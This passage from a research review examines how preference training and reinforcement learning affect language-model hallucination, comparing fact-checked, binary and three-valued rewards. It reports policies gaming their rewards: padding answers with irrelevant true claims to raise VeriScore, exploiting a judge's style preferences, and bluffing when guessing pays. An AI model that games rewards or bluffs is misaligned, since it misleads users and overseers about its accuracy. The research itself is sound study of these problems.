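| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | −3.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | +2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | +4.4 |

The seven models' average error rate was 22.0% before DPO and 22.1% after it. Chaduvula and colleagues emphasise that DPO often made models less factual, and the rate rose for five of the seven. The percentages are consistent with 500 test answers per model. At that size, only the rises for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B and the fall for Qwen3-8B stand out from sampling noise.

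The two models that improved started with by far the highest error rates. Preference data may help a model that makes many errors and slightly harm one that makes few, though seven models are too few to establish that. All seven had already been through chat training, so for most of them the experiment was probably a second round of preference training.

In a second version of DPO, the team swapped the chosen and rejected labels wherever the chosen answer was false and the rejected one true, and gave extra weight to pairs with one true and one false answer. All seven models had a lower hallucination rate after this version than after standard DPO. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so the improvement may partly reflect its particular criteria for factual accuracy.

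Choosing training answers for accuracy doesn't always reduce hallucination much. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on answers that an automatic fact-checker had scored highly. SFT reduced hallucination by 1.0 point in long answers and 0.4 in short ones, while DPO reduced it by 8.5 and 3.4. The paper notes that even the preferred answers still contained factual errors.

Length can also bias preference training toward shorter answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that the more factual answer in a pair tends to be shorter because it leaves out doubtful statements, and that DPO training on such pairs led the policy to write much shorter answers. Answer length, the same cue that made Llama 2's biographies longer and less accurate, can therefore make another policy more accurate by making it say less.

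### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models also train on tasks with checkable answers, where a program replaces the reward model, for example by giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Labellers' preference for fluent prose can't affect this reward, but several studies from 2025 found that such training increases hallucination.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions. Models trained only with additional reinforcement learning hallucinated more, as did models trained only to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Models trained with both tended to hallucinate less. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on its own is unstable, since models trained this way more often got stuck in repetition or gave a final answer that didn't follow from their reasoning.

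Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also found that this training significantly increases hallucination. They attribute the increase to noisy updates, randomness in the policy's answers, and a tendency to get stuck on poor solutions. The logit equation from Shang and colleagues shows how a policy can get stuck. Since a wrong answer earns 0, a policy that almost always gives the same wrong answer has an average reward $V$ close to 0. The difference $r(y) - V$ for that answer is then also close to 0, so training hardly makes the answer less likely.

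A simple right-or-wrong reward also treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) includes an unanswerable question that asks how many words a speech should contain at 150 words a minute, without giving the speech's duration. A policy trained only on solvable problems has never been rewarded for pointing out that information is missing.

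None of this involves preferences, so a reasoning model that hallucinates more than its predecessor isn't evidence against reward models.

### Why a chatbot's hallucination rate doesn't identify the cause

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. *HALoGEN* (2025) measured 14 language models, from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, and found that even the best of them got between 4% and 86% of their facts wrong, depending on the subject. Those models are several generations old, so the range is a poor guide to the error rates of leading 2026 models, but the dependence on subject is more likely to still hold. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, had a hallucination rate of 42% in Chaduvula and colleagues' tests and roughly 60% in those of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

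Even a reliable rate for a finished chatbot wouldn't show where its errors came from. If $H$ is the hallucination rate on some fixed test, the total change since pretraining is a sum over stages:

$$H_{\text{final}} - H_{\text{pretrained}} = \Delta_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta_{\text{preferences}} + \Delta_{\text{checkable}}$$

For most commercial models, outsiders can measure only $H_{\text{final}}$. They would need copies of the model from before and after the preference stage to find $\Delta_{\text{preferences}}$. Companies may also repeat or mix the stages, and successive chatbots often differ in their pretraining too.

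Meta's Llama 2 chat model scored 19.9 points below the pretrained model on biographies, but comparing only those two models can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from that of preference training. Lin and colleagues tested each stage of their own training and found that more than three quarters of the drop in accuracy came from SFT. That proportion may not hold for Llama 2, because Meta used different training data.

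The effect of preference training also depends on the earlier fine-tuning. In the same experiments, adding factual pairs to DPO gained 2.6 points after standard SFT but 1.6 after FLAME SFT. A result measured on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

To blame the reward model, researchers would need an even narrower comparison, because $\Delta_{\text{preferences}}$ also depends on the prompts, the strength of the KL penalty and the length of training. They would have to train copies of one policy against reward models that differ in factual accuracy and as little else as possible, then count the true and false claims in the answers. Lin et al. and Chaduvula et al. came close by changing the preference pairs, but they used DPO, which has no separate reward model to test on a benchmark.

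## Rewards that check facts or pay for admitting ignorance

If preference rewards leave false answers in place because they contain too little information about truth, adding that information should lower the hallucination rate. Experiments that add it test both this explanation and the proposed fix, provided that the starting policy, prompts and training method stay the same. If the policy becomes more accurate than it was before training, a useful signal was available that ordinary rewards did not use. Evidence that an ordinary reward does harm would have to show that a policy trained on it becomes less accurate than it was before training.

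### Preference pairs ranked by a fact-checking program

The oldest of these remedies keeps preference training and changes only the source of the labels. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, 2023) had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored every answer with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the reference text. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people gave up to 13,320 pairs without human labels.

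They also tried a score that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The share of those answers that matched the most common one was used as a measure of the model's confidence. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Llama 2 7B | Biographies: correct / false | Share correct | Medical: correct / false | Share correct |
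|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on Wikipedia scores | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on confidence scores | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then DPO on Wikipedia scores | 19.9 / 4.1 | 83.1% | 9.4 / 5.3 | 68.2% |

Meta had already trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF, but further training on the fact-ranked pairs removed more than a third of its false claims in biographies and slightly increased the number of correct ones. RLHF had therefore not made the model as accurate as it could be. Training on the confidence scores, which add no outside information, removed more than half of the SFT model's false biographical claims, so a language model's own uncertainty contains some information about which claims are false.

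The experiment did not include DPO on ordinary preference pairs from the same SFT model, so it can't separate the effect of the fact scores from that of preference training in general. The gain also depends on the test. Lin and colleagues used much the same method on Llama 2 7B and gained only about four points, perhaps because their biographies included less famous people.

The policy trains on the same kind of score that measures its progress, so Tian and colleagues also paid people to check answers from the Llama 1 versions. The checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The gain on medical questions was 27 points by the program's scores and 18 points by the checkers' count.

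GPT-4 rated the trained policies less conversational than the SFT model on 78% of 40 Llama 1 prompts and 66% of 32 Llama 2 prompts, and some of their biographies no longer followed chronological order. The method also needs a good reference text for each topic. Having people check facts instead is slow. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a professional took about nine minutes to check one biography, and checking 505 cost about $2,000.

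Labels on whole answers are also imprecise, because DPO makes every sentence of the chosen answer more likely, including the false ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences of chosen answers and the false sentences of rejected ones. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) takes its labels from several automatic checkers, which should reduce the effect of any one checker's mistakes.

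### Checking each answer against documents

As a policy changes during training, it makes new mistakes that pairs made beforehand can't cover. Reinforcement learning can cover them if a program checks each answer as the policy writes it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same prompts with the same algorithm and changed only the reward, which makes it the closest available test of the diagnosis. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

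To build their own reward, they first picked real chatbot prompts that call for checkable facts and stored up to ten web pages for each, dropping prompts with fewer than three. During training, a search program selects the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the answer against those passages for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

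They compared this binary reward with an LLM judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10 and with VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of false claims for long answers and the share of questions answered falsely for short answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval (chat quality) | Average of ten general tests |
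|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the quality judge made long answers slightly less accurate, while training on either fact-based reward cut hallucination by at least a third. The small drop in accuracy is probably real, because hallucination rose on both long-answer tests for both Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. On short questions, hallucination fell slightly for both models. A judge that rewards detail would produce this pattern, since only long answers have room for more claims.

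In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1. The reward model in the Schrödinger's cat example likewise barely distinguished the two accounts.

Two things limit the comparison. The quality judge was a prompted language model, not a reward model fitted to people's choices, so the result applies to preference training only if such reward models would score answers similarly. The researchers also stopped a run when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test, so the runs may have differed in length. The grading was fairly independent of the training, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini graded the long answers, while Qwen3-32B checked them during training.

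Using VeriScore as the reward lowered hallucination but also lowered chat quality by 12 points. The policy raised its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements and by replacing details with general remarks that are hard to get wrong.

The binary reward instead favors short answers, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. With a KL weight of 0.001, the policy in one test run learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. In the main run, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so nearly everything the policy dropped was false.

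Both fact-based rewards depend on the documents. The binary reward doesn't penalize a false claim unless a stored page contradicts it, and VeriScore counts a true claim as false if the search fails to support it. Dropping prompts with fewer than three pages probably also removed obscure topics, where a policy is most likely to invent things. Checking also takes a lot of computation, because a 32-billion-parameter model has to read every answer the policy samples. The binary reward used four copies of this model on eight high-end graphics processors, and it was still two to four times faster than VeriScore, which checks claims one at a time.

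### When a guess pays

The binary reward also gives 1 to "I don't know", so a policy could earn the maximum by never answering anything. To see why that is a danger, and why rewards that pay only for correct answers have the opposite problem, suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $u$ and a false answer costs $c$. A policy whose best guess has probability $p$ of being right expects $p - (1-p)c$ from guessing. This is more than $u$ when

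$$p > \frac{u + c}{1 + c}$$

| Reward scheme | Correct | Abstention | False | Guess if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual exam or benchmark grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward in TruthRL | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Three-valued reward in TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Binary retrieval reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice when answers are graded right or wrong and abstaining earns no credit, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed are graded this way. They argue that developers who optimise for such tests teach their models to bluff.

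They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. Putting $u = 0$ and $c = t/(1-t)$ into the formula gives a threshold of $t$. A 90% threshold needs a deduction of 9 points, and a 75% threshold needs 3. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% case, which would set the threshold at 67%.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

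Kalai and colleagues also argue that many errors arise in pretraining, before any reward is used. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing else about a person predicts the date. Preference training can only affect whether the model guesses at a birthday it never learned.

The binary retrieval reward did not teach the policy to abstain every time, although the last row of the table suggests that it should. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy changes the odds of one answer against another only if their rewards differ. A correct answer and an abstention both earn 1, so the odds between them stay the same as before training, while false answers become very rare.

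Suppose that, on one question, the starting policy answers correctly 60% of the time, answers falsely 38% and abstains 2%. If training removes the false answers, the policy answers correctly 97% of the time and abstains 3%. On a harder question, the starting policy answers correctly 2% of the time, answers falsely 88% and abstains 10%. Removing the false answers makes it abstain 83% of the time. So the policy abstains mostly where it used to be wrong, even though the reward is never higher for a correct answer than for an abstention.

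The results on short questions fit this account. On PopQA, the trained policy abstained on 55% of questions. False answers fell by 44 percentage points, and correct ones by only about two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, false answers fell by about 22 points and correct ones by about five. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so the policy hadn't lost any knowledge. It had learned to say "I don't know", which it could not have learned this way if it had never abstained before training.

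### Ranking an abstention between right and wrong

A three-valued reward directly sets how confident a model must be for answering to earn more than abstaining on average. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, and compared this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, then tested it on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

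GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one false answer. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both earn −1, so the policy learns nothing. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention earns 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so it becomes more likely. If a group contains only correct answers and abstentions, the abstentions earn less than average and become less likely.

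| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average of four tests | No documents: correct | False | Abstained | With documents: correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

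The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic. Without documents, it turned 15 abstentions per 100 questions into about five correct answers and ten false ones. Changing only the reward for abstaining cut false answers from 63% to 21%, but it also reduced correct answers by about six per 100 questions, or about eight with documents. The choice of grader made little difference, since the trained policy's rate of false answers on CRAG was between 18% and 20% with each of three language models as grader.

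The RLHF row is weaker evidence about preference rewards than it looks. RLHF raised the rate of false answers when the model answered without documents but lowered it when the model had them. Wei and colleagues also don't describe the reward model they used.

They also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, with documents. By the formula above, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%.

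| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they measure truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, which builds in the same 50% threshold. If a false answer subtracted three points, as it might in medicine, the policy trained with 0.5 would score highest (3.1, against −1.6 for the policy trained with 0), so the best reward depends on how much harm a false answer does.

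Training a model to abstain can easily make it abstain too often. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this model abstained 91% of the time and got 2% right, down from 83%. The three-valued policy kept its accuracy on GSM8K, at 85%. But when a rule-based checker replaced the language model that graded answers during training, the three-valued policy gave false answers to 3.6% of CRAG questions and abstained on essentially all the rest. The likely cause is that the checker rejected correct answers because of their wording, so almost every attempt looked like a mistake.

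*KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-valued reward can cause this kind of collapse. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO gets no training signal and the policy keeps abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) argues that the 50% threshold ignores a question's difficulty. Its reward for abstaining ranges from 1 when all the policy's attempts at a question fail to −1 when they all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to answer very easy questions and to abstain on very hard ones. The break-even point is still 50%, though, because abstaining and attempting are both worth 0 on average when half of the attempts succeed.

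Online training appears to matter as well. Wei and colleagues built DPO pairs in which the preferred answer was "I don't know" on questions the model couldn't answer and a correct answer on the others. With documents, false answers averaged 51% after one round of DPO. They fell to 32% after three rounds with fresh pairs, then rose to 43% after a fourth, compared with 19% for the reinforcement-learning run.

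### Judges that reason or write rubrics

Another approach is to have a general judge think, or write criteria, before it scores. Reasoning helped judges much less on JudgeBench's Knowledge pairs than on its logic puzzles, and rubrics have a similar limit. When Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write a rubric for each question, its Factuality score fell, but its accuracy on RewardBench 2's instruction-following items, where the question contains the requirements, rose from 45.0% to 56.7%. Qwen3-8B's Factuality score fell from 52.2% to 47.7% with one specially trained rubric writer and to 43.1% with another.

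The rubric writer is given the question but not the answers, so it can't point to the false claim in an answer. A criterion like "be accurate" doesn't tell a judge that a Test match lasts up to five days. When Yue and colleagues classified Qwen3-8B's failures with its own rubrics, 34% came from missing criteria and 24% from rigid or misplaced ones. Their reusable judging guidance did raise Factuality accuracy. It also improved best-of-N answers, but best-of-N doesn't train the policy.

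The few results on trained policies are not encouraging. The policy that Lai and colleagues trained with RRM-32B, a reasoning judge, collapsed. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a more informative test, in which the checker had the same retrieved documents but rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving the yes-or-no verdict. The policy learned to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles. A judge that has the relevant facts can therefore still reward style if it scores on a scale.

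Wei and colleagues rewarded the policy for the quality of its reasoning as well as its final answer. The best of three ways of combining the two rewards raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1, but about 19% of answers were still false and slightly fewer were correct.

Reasoning and rubrics also make scoring slower and more compute-intensive, because the judge has to write a long text for each score. Wang and colleagues describe the inference compute as heavy and offer their diffusion reward models as an alternative that needs less. These models improved the policy in their RLHF experiments, but they scored near chance on JudgeBench Knowledge, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better fact-checking.

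### Training data balanced for style

The remedy RM-Bench most directly suggests is to keep reward models from learning stylistic preferences. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted their preference pairs, the reward model lost most of its preference for elaborate false answers but hardly improved at detecting errors.

With no style bias, $b$ is zero in the odds formula for elaborate answers, and training a policy multiplies the odds of a false answer against a true one by $e^{-a/\beta}$, where $a$ is how much an error lowers the score. False answers should then become rarer as long as the reward model penalizes errors at all. The size of the improvement depends on $a$, which style balancing barely changes. A style-balanced reward model should therefore help most on questions where elaborate answers are more often false, and on errors that the model can already detect.

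None of these experiments tested that prediction on a policy. The closest is the DPO run in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, where the two answers in each pair differed in length by less than 10%. This limit was meant to stop the policy from learning to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones, a problem described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The length-matched run reduced hallucination in long answers by about a third as much as the binary reward did. But its pairs were also ranked by VeriScore, so the improvement can't be attributed to the length matching. A direct test would train a separate policy against each of Wang, Donoway and Murfet's two reward models, before and after reweighting, and count the false claims in each policy's answers.
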